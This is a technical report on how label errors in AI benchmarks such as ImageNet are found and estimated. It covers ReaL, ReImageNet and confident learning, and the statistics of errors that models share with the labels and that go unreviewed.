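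Their example has 3,000 specimens, with the resolver applied to 200 from each of the four combinations of results, or 800 in total. The new test's sensitivity is 90% against the imperfect reference, but the estimate from the resolved samples is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Applying the resolver to randomly chosen specimens would take about 1,450 tests to reach the same precision.

The calculation is simpler for overall accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose reviewers check *m* randomly chosen undisputed items and find *k* shared errors. If *U* is the undisputed share of the test set, the estimate of *b* is *U* × *k*/*m*. Subtracting this from the auditing model's corrected score gives an estimate of its true accuracy.

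The 1,000-item example with 20 shared errors has 935 undisputed items. A random sample of 200 of them should contain about four of the errors. If reviewers find exactly four, each sampled item represents about 4.7 items, so the estimate is about 19 shared errors, or 1.9% of the test set. The auditing model's corrected score of 97.0% then becomes an estimated accuracy of 95.1%, close to the true 95.0%. Reviewers check 265 items in total, including the 65 disputed ones, instead of all 1,000.

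With so few errors, the estimate of *b* is only accurate to within about 2 percentage points. An exact 95% interval is asymmetric, running from about 0.5% to 4.7% of the test set. The sample is more useful for measuring the problem than for fixing it, because correcting the four wrong labels, though worthwhile, would leave about 16 others.

A sample of this size can't reliably rank two close models. The rival in the earlier example truly leads the auditing model by one point, but trails it by 1.8 points on the corrected labels. Reviewing 200 undisputed items would on average recover the true lead, but with a margin of error of about three points. Getting the margin below one point would take a random sample of roughly 620 of the 935.

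Choosing the items deliberately is much more efficient here. As with a panel of auditing models, reviewing every item on which either model disagrees with the label gives the exact difference in the models' accuracy, if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The rival disagrees with the gold label on only 23 of the 935 undisputed items, so maintainers could rank the two models by reviewing those 23 and the 65 disputed items. They would still need the random sample to estimate each model's accuracy and how many wrong labels a future model might be tested against.

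If a random sample of undisputed items contains no shared errors, their rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. This limit is the rate *r* at which the chance of finding none, about (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 5%. Finding none in 200 items is therefore still compatible with a rate of 1.5%, or 14 shared errors among 935 items. Finding none in 30 is compatible with a rate of 10%, or more than 90 shared errors among the 935. Some AI audits have sampled items that no model flagged, and this rule helps interpret the smaller ones.

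### What is different about AI benchmarks

A chlamydia test has only two possible results, so when the new test and culture are both wrong about a specimen, they agree, and discrepant resolution misses the error. With 1,000 image classes, two wrong answers can differ, as "quill" and "fur coat" do for the feather boa photo, and the reviewer then sees the item. Disputed-only review should therefore catch more wrong labels there, unless the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. If a benchmark's only labels are "harmful" and "not harmful", disputed-only review has the same weakness as discrepant resolution.

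Most benchmarks use overall accuracy, which avoids the problem with sensitivity, but the problem returns when maintainers report accuracy for each class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos per class, so two shared errors in one class can shift that class's accuracy by about four points while barely changing overall accuracy.

A biased benchmark can also do damage for longer, because people keep using its corrected labels to score models that had no part in the correction. Discrepant resolution usually serves a study of one new test, and later studies can collect fresh specimens. But benchmark items don't run out, so maintainers can go back to the undisputed ones years later. Researchers in the BIOFIRE study could retest a disagreement only if enough of the specimen was left.

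Unlike a laboratory's resolver, which is usually another assay, a benchmark's reviewer is usually a person and may be swayed by seeing the model's answer. Reviewers may also distrust a label more if they know a model disputed it. Maintainers can guard against this by mixing the sampled undisputed items with the disputed ones and hiding which are which. Using an automated verifier as the reviewer, as Berriche and colleagues did, brings back the sister-test problem, because the verifier may share some of the other models' mistakes.

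The FDA's demand for a reference standard is the hardest to meet. A trained annotator with the full list of classes may be good enough for a photo, but on a research-level physics question the best available reviewer may be less accurate than the model. The FDA says that a resolver that falls short of a reference standard provides little or no usable information about the new test. That is too strict if the aim is only to learn whether the model or the labels are more accurate, because reviewer mistakes that favor each equally don't reverse the answer.

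Estimating *b* requires a much more accurate reviewer, because shared errors are rare and correct labels are common. In the 1,000-item example, a reviewer who checked the whole set and wrongly rejected 2% of the correct undisputed labels would report about 18 false errors on top of the 20 real ones. An estimate from a random sample would have the same bias and come out at nearly twice the true value. Maintainers can guard against this by having a second expert check each error reported in the sample, which adds little work when there are only a few.

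## ImageNet ReaL: human review where models disputed the label

The best-known correction of this kind in machine learning is ReaL ("reassessed labels"), which Beyer and colleagues made for the ImageNet validation set in 2020. According to Synced's *Google & DeepMind Researchers Revamp ImageNet* (2020), Beyer had been looking at the "mistakes" of BiT-L, a classifier his team at Google had published the year before, and suspected that most were label errors. He told Synced that he expected to find some bad labels but "had no idea what the likely conclusion would be".

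BiT-L was later one of the models used to propose the new labels. All five authors had worked on either BiT or another classifier, CPC, and these two projects supplied three of the six models whose proposals reviewers saw. This overlap is a good reason to check whether the method favored those models, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### Choosing the candidate labels

Beyer and colleagues started with 19 classifiers that differed in design, training method and use of data from outside ImageNet. For each image, they listed the original label and every model's top answer. Because an image can show several objects, they also included some of the models' other answers. Each model scores all 1,000 classes on each of the 50,000 images, which makes 50 million pairs of image and class. They added a class to an image's list if the pair ranked among a model's 150,000 highest by either of two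 measures of confidence, unless it did so only once across all the models and both measures. The lists averaged 13 candidates per image, too many for a crowdworker to judge carefully.

To shorten the lists of candidate labels, the researchers had five computer-vision experts label 256 images using the full lists. They then tried every subset of the 19 models and kept those with recall above 97%, meaning that their lists contained more than 97% of the labels the experts had accepted. From these, they chose the subset with the highest precision, the share of listed candidates that the experts accepted.

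Six models remained: VGG-16 and Inception v3, two older classifiers; CPC v2, which learns partly without labels; a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photos; and BiT-M and BiT-L. Their lists averaged 7.4 candidates per image, with a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 28.3%, about twice the precision of the full lists.

The recall figure may be too high. The experts judged only labels already on the full lists, so the figure doesn't account for objects that all 19 models and the original label missed. The search also compared more than half a million subsets on the same 256 images, and the best-scoring subset in such a search usually does a little worse on new images.

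### Half the images go unreviewed

Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without review for the 25,111 images where all the models agreed with it. People checked the other 24,889.

The rule is more cautious than relying on one strong auditing model, because any of several models could flag an image for review. VGG-16, the weakest, disagrees with the original label on 28.4% of the validation set, or about 14,200 images, while BiT-L disagrees on only about 6,200. VGG-16 was often wrong, but it flagged at least 8,000 images that BiT-L alone would have missed.

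Beyer and colleagues wrote that they could "safely" keep the labels on which all models agreed, but this was an assumption, and they reported no separate check of those 25,111 labels. A check would have taken little work. If reviewers had checked 300 of these images, chosen at random, and found no errors, the error rate would probably have been below 1%, or about 250 images.

A label can also be incomplete when the models agree on it. If none of the models proposes "desk" for a photo of a monitor on a desk, the image skips review with "monitor" as its only label, and a later model that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

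### Combining the raters' answers

When an image had more than eight candidate labels, the researchers split them into several tasks using WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet took its classes. This produced 37,988 tasks, and five crowdworkers did each one. For every candidate, a rater answered "yes" if 95% sure that the object was in the image, "no" if 95% sure that it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. Unlike the original procedure, this let a rater compare "quill" with "feather boa", or accept both "desk" and "monitor".

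Raters often disagreed, and some were more careful than others, so Beyer and colleagues combined their answers with the Dawid–Skene method. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method treats the true answer as unknown and describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each response when a particular answer is true. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes, the off-diagonal entries are the rater's chances of making each kind of mistake.

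The confusion matrices are unknown too, so the usual procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' reliability, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes. It can start with the majority vote as a provisional truth and count how often each rater departs from it. It then uses those counts to weight the raters' answers, which gives a better estimate of the truth, and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle.

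Suppose three careless raters say that a feather boa is in the image and two careful raters say that it isn't. The careless raters say "yes" to 80% of the objects that are present and 40% of those that aren't. The careful raters say "yes" to 90% and 5%. If the feather boa is there, the chance of these five answers is 0.8³ × 0.1², or about 0.005. If it isn't, the chance is 0.4³ × 0.95², or about 0.058, which is about 11 times as high. If about 28% of candidate labels are correct, these answers lower the probability that the feather boa is present to about 3%. The method therefore rejects the label, although a majority vote would have accepted it.

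This calculation multiplies the raters' chances together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true answer. If all five raters confuse the same two breeds of terrier, their agreement still counts as evidence that they are right. The same problem limits panels of auditing models. Weighting the raters did help here, as Beyer and colleagues found that simple majority voting did worse against the experts' labels, with a precision of 90.8% and a recall of only 71.8%.

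For images originally labeled as animals, the researchers added the original label as a virtual sixth rater. Crowdworkers struggle to tell similar species apart, and the researchers reasoned that the original labels reflected information from expert websites. But this method counts the label under review as evidence of its own correctness, and gives it more weight if the original labels usually agree with the human raters.

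The original labels did not always reflect expert knowledge, either. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that tigers make up a significant part of the "tiger cat" class, which was meant for striped domestic cats, even though ImageNet has a separate class for tigers.

Beyer and colleagues dropped the 3,163 images that had no accepted label, which left ReaL with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. About 54% of the images in the final set have an original label that nobody reviewed.

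### What the new labels changed

Beyer and colleagues used ReaL to test whether better scores on the original labels still meant better image recognition. They ranked the models by original accuracy and fitted a line to each half. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 extra points on ReaL among the weaker models, but only 0.51 among the stronger ones.

Wrong labels on unreviewed images can't have caused this drop, because those images kept their original labels and a model gets the same number of them right under both sets. The drop comes from the images that people reviewed, including those later removed.

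Beyer and colleagues attribute part of the drop to models learning which of several valid labels was likely to be the original ImageNet label. To test this, they calculated how often a classifier would match the original label if it picked one of an image's ReaL labels at random. For "desktop computer" the rate is 29.9%, because most of those images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. NoisyStudent, one of the strongest models in the study, matched the original label in 71.1% of cases. ReaL gives credit for any valid label, so guessing the original one gives a model no advantage.

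ReaL can also score the original labels as if they were a model's answers.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on the original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of the three best models | 89.03% | 91.20% |
| NoisyStudent | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Original labels | 100% | 90.02% |

BiT-L beats the original labels by about 240 images. Shared errors do not affect this lead because BiT-L and the label get the same credit wherever they agree. NoisyStudent was not among the six proposers, so it may have disagreed with some of the unreviewed labels. Wherever it was right to disagree, it would have lost points, so its true lead could be larger than the measured one.

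Rater error is a bigger concern, because a lead of 240 images is small when people judged almost 25,000. The virtual sixth rater presumably helped the original labels on animals, but raters may also have made mistakes that favored the models. The wider pattern is better evidence for the narrow lead. When Beyer and colleagues considered only images where either the model or the original label was right, but not both, early models clearly lost to the original labels and recent ones won. But those labels are a weak standard for judging still stronger models.

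### A second look at the remaining errors

In a follow-up study, Beyer and colleagues asked raters to examine predictions that were mistakes according to either the original labels or ReaL. Raters saw the image, the model's prediction, the supposedly correct labels and example images of the classes involved. They then decided whether the prediction was clearly wrong, correct, or impossible to judge.

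Better models made fewer clear mistakes, so some of the progress on both sets of labels was real. Raters also found far fewer correct predictions among those counted as wrong under ReaL than among those counted as wrong under the original labels. From this, Beyer and colleagues concluded that ReaL had removed more than half of ImageNet's labeling mistakes.

The study supports the narrower claim that ReaL marks correct predictions wrong less often. It again covered only disputed cases, because every item was a prediction that failed to match a label. To find shared errors, Beyer and colleagues would have had to show raters some predictions that ReaL had marked right.

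Raters often couldn't decide between species or other closely related classes, and on these classes the two sets of labels gave similar results for the strongest models. The researchers suggest that measuring progress on them may require expert annotators. More crowdworkers would not help much if they all lack the same knowledge.

### Did the proposing models gain an advantage?

ReaL could favor the six proposers. Raters saw every proposer's top answer on the images they reviewed. They saw another model's top answer only if it matched a proposer's suggestion or the original label, so a correct answer they never saw counted as wrong. Models outside the six could also lose points for correctly disagreeing with an unreviewed label.

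Beyer and colleagues did not test for such an advantage, but they published both accuracies for every model, so a rough test is possible. The comparisons below are this report's own reading of those figures.

BiT-M, which was a proposer, scores 85.40% on the original labels, the same as a larger version of the Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 that was not a proposer. On ReaL, BiT-M gets 89.02% and the larger ResNeXt gets 89.11%, so being a proposer seems to have given BiT-M no benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller ResNeXt was a proposer, and the two ResNeXt versions probably give many of the same answers.

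Among the weaker models, VGG-16 gains 7.45 points on ReaL. Two models outside the six with similar original accuracy, MoCo v2 and a simpler version of CPC v2, gain 7.21 and 7.18, about a quarter of a point less, or roughly 120 images.

BiT-L trails NoisyStudent by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on ReaL. At the slope of 0.51 for strong models, the gap should have shrunk to about 0.42. The extra narrowing of 0.41 points, or about 190 images, could be an advantage BiT-L gained from helping to propose the ReaL labels. It could also come from differences in training, because NoisyStudent learned partly from labels that an ImageNet-trained model had assigned to extra images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel and colleagues found that the more a model depends on ImageNet's training data, the less it benefits from corrected labels.

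Single pairs are easy to cherry-pick, so the table covers all six proposers. Each proposer's expected ReaL accuracy is linearly interpolated between the nearest non-proposers above and below it in original accuracy. BiT-M has the same original accuracy as the larger ResNeXt, so its expected value is that model's ReaL accuracy.

| Proposer | Original accuracy | Expected ReaL accuracy | Actual ReaL accuracy | Difference in points |
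|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 78.75% | 79.01% | +0.26 |
| Inception v3 | 77.18% | 83.61% | 83.58% | −0.03 |
| ResNeXt-101 (smaller) | 82.65% | 87.64% | 88.19% | +0.55 |
| CPC v2 | 83.25% | 88.10% | 88.33% | +0.23 |
| BiT-M | 85.40% | 89.11% | 89.02% | −0.09 |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.21% | 90.54% | +0.33 |

On average, the proposers score 0.2 points higher than expected, which is about 100 images. This difference could be chance, because models outside the six differ from their expected scores by similar amounts. By the same calculation, ResNet-50 scores 0.45 points higher than expected, and a ResNeXt-101 trained without outside data scores 0.29 points lower.

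Some of the excess may also have causes other than circularity. The search for the best subset favored models whose candidates the experts accepted, and such models should do well on accurate labels anyway. The smaller ResNeXt, which has the largest excess, was trained on Instagram photos, while its two neighbors in the comparison were trained only on ImageNet.

Beyer and colleagues also used BiT-L to clean the ImageNet training set, removing the roughly 10% of images on which it disagreed with the label, and then trained other models on the rest. This provides a second check, because if ReaL were biased toward BiT-L's predictions, the filtering should raise accuracy on ReaL more than on the original labels. For ResNet-50, the gains were nearly the same on both. After 90 passes through the data, filtering added 0.4 points on the original labels and 0.3 on ReaL, and after 900 passes it added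 1.5 and 1.7.

Any advantage for the proposers is therefore probably at most a few tenths of a point. That could decide a near tie, such as the one between BiT-L and NoisyStudent, but it is too small to explain the drop in slope.

### Mistakes that all the models learned

These comparisons can detect an advantage only if some models have it and others don't. Every classifier in the study had learned from ImageNet's training labels. Even MoCo v2, which learns image representations without labels, needs labeled examples to connect those representations to class names. Beyer and colleagues expected the training labels to have the same kinds of errors as the validation labels.

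The "canoe" class shows how such an error could escape human review. In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues report that the class's validation images show only kayaks, and that its training images include many kayaks among the canoes. ImageNet has no kayak class, so a classifier trained on those images may well predict "canoe" for a kayak. If all the models do, their predictions match the label and the image never reaches a rater.

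Weak models can learn these habits too, so VGG-16's many disagreements with the original labels provide limited protection. On "desktop computer", VGG-16 matched the original label 60.0% of the time, twice the 29.9% expected from a random choice among the valid labels. Although it was a much worse classifier than NoisyStudent, it too had learned to predict which object ImageNet's makers had searched for.

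If 500 of the unreviewed labels were wrong and every ImageNet-trained model repeated them, each of those models would score about 1.1 points too high on ReaL, whether or not it was a proposer. These errors would not change the differences in the table above. But a model that had never trained on ImageNet and answered all 500 correctly would score 1.1 points too low, or 2.1 points too low relative to the others.

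Finding these errors would require either a model trained on other labels or human review of the 25,111 images. Volkov and colleagues later reviewed them when they re-annotated the whole validation set.

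## Complete re-annotations of ImageNet as a check on earlier corrections

Reviewers who check every image can count the errors that the labels share with a model, which they would miss by checking only disputed images. A random sample of all images gives a good estimate with less work. If 4% of ImageNet's validation labels were errors shared with some model, a sample of 10,000 images would estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. But reviewers can still misjudge the images they check, and those who checked ImageNet differed widely in skill and in what they counted as a correct label.

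### Which images earlier reviewers opened

In 2020, Tsipras and colleagues drew ten random images from each class, so their 10,000 images included many whose labels matched every model's prediction. The study's weak point was that its annotators were untrained. For nearly 40% of images, annotators asked about one label at a time accepted some other label at least as often as the original. When they chose the main object from a short list that included the original label, they picked that label for only about 80% of images. Some of the other 20% had wrong labels or several objects, but sometimes the annotators probably couldn't tell two breeds of terrier apart. They also accepted the best models' predictions about as often as the original labels. Tsipras and colleagues warned that such annotators may no longer be able to distinguish real progress from overfitting to ImageNet.

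*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al.), also from 2020, used trained reviewers. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022), three experts reviewed each distinct prediction that 70 models made on 20,000 validation images. People also classified 1,000 of the images themselves, and a panel of five reviewed the human and model answers for those images.

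Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed far fewer images. A panel of five examined the 676 images that ViT-3B, a large classifier, got wrong according to Shankar's labels. The panel checked these closely, in one case accepting "taxi" for a plain yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. It judged that 298 of the 676 answers were correct or unclear, or had a faulty label, which raised ViT-3B's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel then reviewed 198 new predictions from a second model, Greedy Soups, and found that 92 were correct or had a problematic label.

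Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only images whose label at least one of two auditing models disputed. They acknowledge that they never examined an image if both models repeated its wrong label.

Their comparison with people has a related problem. On the updated labels, the best human from Shankar's study scored 97.4% on the 1,000 images, behind ViT-3B at 97.8% and Greedy Soups at 98.6%. But the panel had reviewed the models' mistakes a second time, and had seen the human's mistakes only on images that one of the models also got wrong. Of the ViT-3B mistakes that Shankar's reviewers had judged, the panel reclassified about a third (158 of 455) as correct. If a third of the human's roughly 26 remaining mistakes were also reclassified, the human would score about 98.3%, ahead of ViT-3B and close to Greedy Soups.

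### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues reviewed all 50,000 validation images to create a new label set, ReImageNet. Their seven annotators were not specialists, but they trained on classes chosen for their difficulty. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that one person would usually handle the classes most easily confused with each other. Before labeling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class, using sources such as iNaturalist, which has expert-verified wildlife photos. The researchers also gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

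For each image, annotators saw 20 class predictions from OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, and five boxes drawn by an object detector. They could ignore both, draw their own boxes and pick a class from a menu. They could also use information from outside the image. For example, the team traced one photo labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper.

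The annotators rejected the original labels of 6,036 images, or roughly 12%. Of these images, 4,150 show a different ImageNet class and 1,886 show no ImageNet class.

These totals depend on class definitions that Volkov and colleagues revised. When a class name didn't fit the photos, they preferred to change the name rather than discard the photos. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, is supposed to mean spikes of grain, but most of its photos show corn. Once the definition covers corn, those labels count as correct. Under the original definitions, the share of wrong labels would be higher than 12%.

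Labeling rules also explain part of the rise in images with several valid classes, from 14.9% in ReaL to 33.3% in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, and they attribute the high figure to that rule. They later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately, because tiny objects made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked. But annotators still label both a keyboard and its space bar, and they label a television even if it appears only in a mirror. The software also adds broader classes automatically, so every image labeled "agaric" is also labeled "mushroom".

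The rest of the rise may come from images that ReaL's raters never saw. Unreviewed images kept their single original label, so all 7,443 of ReaL's multi-label images are among the 24,889 that people reviewed. These make up 30% of the reviewed images, which is much closer to ReImageNet's figure.

### Different labels, nearly the same score

In their supplement, Volkov and colleagues score models on earlier label sets and then on ReImageNet's labels for the same images. The table shows the results for EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested. The shares of rejected labels come from the group sizes in their tables and include images left with no valid class.

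| Label set | Images | Original label rejected | Several valid classes | EVA-02 on this set | EVA-02 on ReImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18.0% | 21.6% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.3% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 15.4% | 14.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% | 91.4% | – |

EVA-02's score varies by almost 12 points depending on who reviewed the labels. Tsipras's crowdworkers rejected four times the share of original labels that Shankar's experts did. ReaL's raters reviewed only half the images but rejected more original labels than ReImageNet's annotators, who reviewed all of them.

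EVA-02 scores almost exactly the same on ReaL's labels as on ReImageNet's, but only because large differences cancel out. On the 3,583 images where ReaL has a single label that differs from the original, EVA-02 scores 30.5% with ReaL's labels and 71.5% with ReImageNet's. GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, rises from 37.5% to 58.4%. ReaL's crowdworkers probably rejected many correct labels on these images or missed other valid ones. On images with several ReaL labels, EVA-02 falls from 88.1% with ReaL's labels to 83.4% with ReImageNet's, perhaps because ReImageNet's stricter definitions excluded some labels that ReaL's raters had accepted.

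The supplement gives no figure for the 25,111 labels that ReaL kept without review. The closest figures are for the 35,811 images whose only ReaL label is the original one, a group that includes all the unreviewed images and is 70% made up of them. Switching to ReImageNet's labels lowers EVA-02's accuracy on this group from 98.2% to 96.0% and raises GPT-5.4's from 83.0% to 84.1%. Shared errors would produce this pattern, since correcting them lowers the accuracy of a classifier that learned ImageNet's mistakes and raises that of a model that didn't.

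EVA-02's two scores imply that on between 2% and 4% of the group, or roughly 700 to 1,400 images, it repeats a label that ReImageNet's annotators rejected. Some of these images are probably among the 10,700 that ReaL's raters reviewed, so the number of shared errors in the unreviewed half remains unknown. Volkov and colleagues have released their labels, so anyone with a list of the images that skipped review could count those errors.

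### A stronger auditing model can miss more wrong labels

At an earlier stage of the same project, Kisel and colleagues used new labels for 625 of the classes, leaving out mostly wildlife that only experts can identify. They report how often each model's prediction matches the original label, the new label and both. Subtracting the last figure from the first gives a more direct measure, the share of images on which the model repeats an original label that the annotators rejected.

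For EVA-02, this difference is 5.76% of 31,250 images (90.13% minus 84.37%), or 1,800 of the 2,972 images on which the annotators replaced the original label with other classes.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Rejected labels it repeats | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 1,800 | 61% |
| DINOv3 with nearest neighbors | 84.2% | 1,597 | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 1,416 | 48% |
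| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 1,128 | 38% |

If reviewers had checked only the labels in these classes that EVA-02 disputed, they would have missed about three fifths of the wrong ones. The earlier estimate for ResNet-50, a far weaker classifier, was a little over a third. The two figures cover different classes, but they don't support the idea that a stronger classifier would share fewer errors with the labels.

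DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are useful to compare because their accuracy on the original labels is almost identical. DINOv3 learns to represent images without labels, but in this test it classified each photo using the labels of the 11 most similar photos in ImageNet's training set. SigLIP 2 matches photos to class names. DINOv3 repeated 181 more of the rejected labels than SigLIP 2 did.

GPT-4o would have missed the fewest wrong labels of the four models, but reviewers would have had more than twice as many images to check as with EVA-02. GPT-4o's predictions differ from 23.6% of the original labels, compared with 9.9% for EVA-02.

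### Why multimodal models gained the most

Every model Volkov and colleagues tested scores higher on ReImageNet's labels than on the original ones, but the gains differ greatly. The scores below leave out images with no valid class.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change in points | Change as a share of original errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 21% |
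| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 19% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 17% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 1% |

A model with a low score has more room to improve, so the last column divides each gain by the model's original error rate. The difference remains after this adjustment, with gains of about a fifth of the original error rate for Qwen3-VL, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, and much less for EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's labels.

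One explanation is that the ImageNet-trained classifiers had learned the quirks of the old labels and lost points when the annotators fixed them. EVA-02's score would then have changed little because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Kisel and colleagues' data fit this explanation. On the 625 classes, EVA-02 lost credit for 5.76% of images and gained it for 5.67%, while GPT-4o lost credit for 3.61% and gained it for 9.57%. The gains are somewhat inflated because they count any answer as correct when an image has no valid class, but this doesn't affect the losses.

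The other explanation is that model suggestions influenced the annotators, so the new labels favor models that make similar predictions. The timing is evidence against this being the main cause. In Kisel and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL had already gained 7.9 points and GPT-4o 6.0 before the project began showing annotators predictions from multimodal language models. At that stage, annotators saw OpenCLIP's predictions. If those had influenced them strongly, SigLIP 2 should have recovered a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.4, since its design is closer to OpenCLIP's, but it didn't.

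This test is imperfect because Qwen3-VL processes images with a version of SigLIP 2 and may share some of OpenCLIP's tendencies. InternVL3.5, which uses a different image encoder, still gained 8.3 points.

Better evidence comes from 159 photos of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert relabeled. On the expert's labels, SigLIP 2's accuracy rises from 67.9% to 91.8% and GPT-4o's from 64.2% to 84.3%, while EVA-02's rises only from 73.6% to 80.5%. The same kinds of models gain most, even though an expert should be hard to sway with a model's suggestion. However, the sample is small, and these four classes are notorious for bad labels.

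Learned quirks therefore probably account for most of the difference. Model suggestions may still influence annotators to a smaller degree, especially as Volkov and colleagues have begun a verification phase in which annotators see predictions from the multimodal models that Kisel and colleagues tested. To measure this influence, they could ask annotators to label a random sample of images with all suggestions hidden.

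### When two models agree against the new labels

Volkov and colleagues also looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 give the same answer. That answer is wrong on 4.74% of these images, according to ReImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4 is right on only 77.64% of all images with a valid class, so the two models can agree on at most about 81.5% of them and give the same wrong answer on at most 3.9%.

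The 4.74% is calculated without regard to the original label, so these images are not the same as shared errors. Both models may repeat the original label on some of them and agree on a different label on others. In some cases the models may be right and ReImageNet wrong.

Volkov and colleagues use the 4.74% as a baseline for finding wrong labels in test sets derived from ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos collected in much the same way, the models agree on 6,801 images and contradict the label on 11.15% of them. They attribute the 436 images above the baseline to wrong labels. This assumes the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets. The assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photos that a classifier gets wrong. Harder photos could produce more shared mistakes even if every label were correct.

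### A second pass with the sources hidden

In a second round by Kisel and colleagues, annotators rechecked the 2,972 images where the first round had replaced the original label. For each image, they saw the first-round label, the original label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without being told which was which.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.37% to 55.20% on the 1,894 images with a single first-round label, and by almost the same amount on the images with several labels.

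GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the first-round label on about half of the single-label images. The annotators adopted its answer or added it to the label in 52.6% of these cases, kept the first-round label without it in 30.9%, and discarded both answers in the remaining 16.5%. Volkov and colleagues later described the cases where annotators did not accept GPT-4o's answer as ones where the annotators had been right the first time. That is too generous, because those cases include the 16.5% where the annotators also discarded the first-round label.

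This rise alone doesn't show that the labels improved, because GPT-4o gains a point whenever annotators accept its answer, whether that answer is right or merely plausible. As with McAdam's coin toss, even random choices would have raised its score on the images where it started with no points.

Kisel and colleagues don't report SigLIP 2's accuracy after the second pass, although annotators saw its answers under the same conditions. If annotators were accepting any plausible suggestion, SigLIP 2 should have gained too. A much smaller gain than GPT-4o's would suggest that annotators found GPT-4o's answers better, though perhaps only more convincing. If both models gained equally, either explanation could still be true.

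The score of a model whose answers the annotators never saw would be more informative. EVA-02 would be a good choice, because its mistakes overlap little with GPT-4o's. If its accuracy also rose, the annotators' copying of GPT-4o's answers would be an unlikely cause.

The second pass also covered only disputed images, in this case those whose new and original labels conflicted. Annotators did not recheck the 26,933 images where the first round had kept the original label, alone or with others. If someone had wrongly accepted "canoe" for a kayak in one of those images, the error would have remained. Volkov and colleagues have since begun a verification phase that could still catch such errors, because annotators are now rechecking images they had already labeled.

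## Sampled checks of the items no model disputed

Few test sets will get the complete re-annotation that ImageNet did. For the others, the best evidence on undetected errors comes from auditors who reviewed some items that no model had flagged, or who chose items without using a model. Most auditors reviewed only the flagged items, so their results show how often a flag is right but not how many wrong labels went unflagged.

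### Confident learning

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), covered ImageNet and nine other test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used confident learning, a method that uses a classifier's probabilities as well as its top answer, to choose which items to review.

The method needs probabilities from a classifier that did not train on the item. Each class's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives the class across all items with that label. Suppose the thresholds are 60% for "quill" and 70% for "feather boa". If the classifier gives a photo labeled "quill" an 80% chance of being a feather boa and a 10% chance of being a quill, the photo passes only the "feather boa" threshold, so the method counts it as a probable feather boa with the wrong label. If the chances are 50%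 for feather boa and 30% for quill, the photo passes neither threshold and the method leaves it out of the count, even though the classifier's top answer differs from the label. When a photo passes several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes.

These counts fill a table of recorded classes against suspected ones. Scaling the table up to the whole test set gives an estimate of how many items of each class carry each wrong label. Items whose recorded and suspected classes differ become candidates for review. The thresholds allow for classes on which the classifier is often unsure, but they can't reveal an error that the classifier shares with the recorded label. If a photo of a feather boa is labeled "quill" and the classifier is 80% sure it shows a quill, the photo passes the "quill" threshold and counts as correctly labeled.

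Five crowdworkers then looked at each candidate the researchers sent out and said whether it matched the recorded label, the suggested one, both or neither. They confirmed an average of 51% of candidates as errors across the ten test sets, from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. This figure is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items.

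ImageNet's later re-annotation gives an idea of how many errors this approach misses. The crowdworkers confirmed 2,916 errors among ImageNet's 5,440 candidates, whereas Volkov and colleagues rejected 6,036 of the original labels when they reviewed every image. Even if all 2,916 were among the labels they rejected, confident learning would have missed about half of the 6,036. It probably missed more, because the 2,916 include images that show both the recorded object and the suggested one, and Volkov and colleagues would not have rejected those labels.

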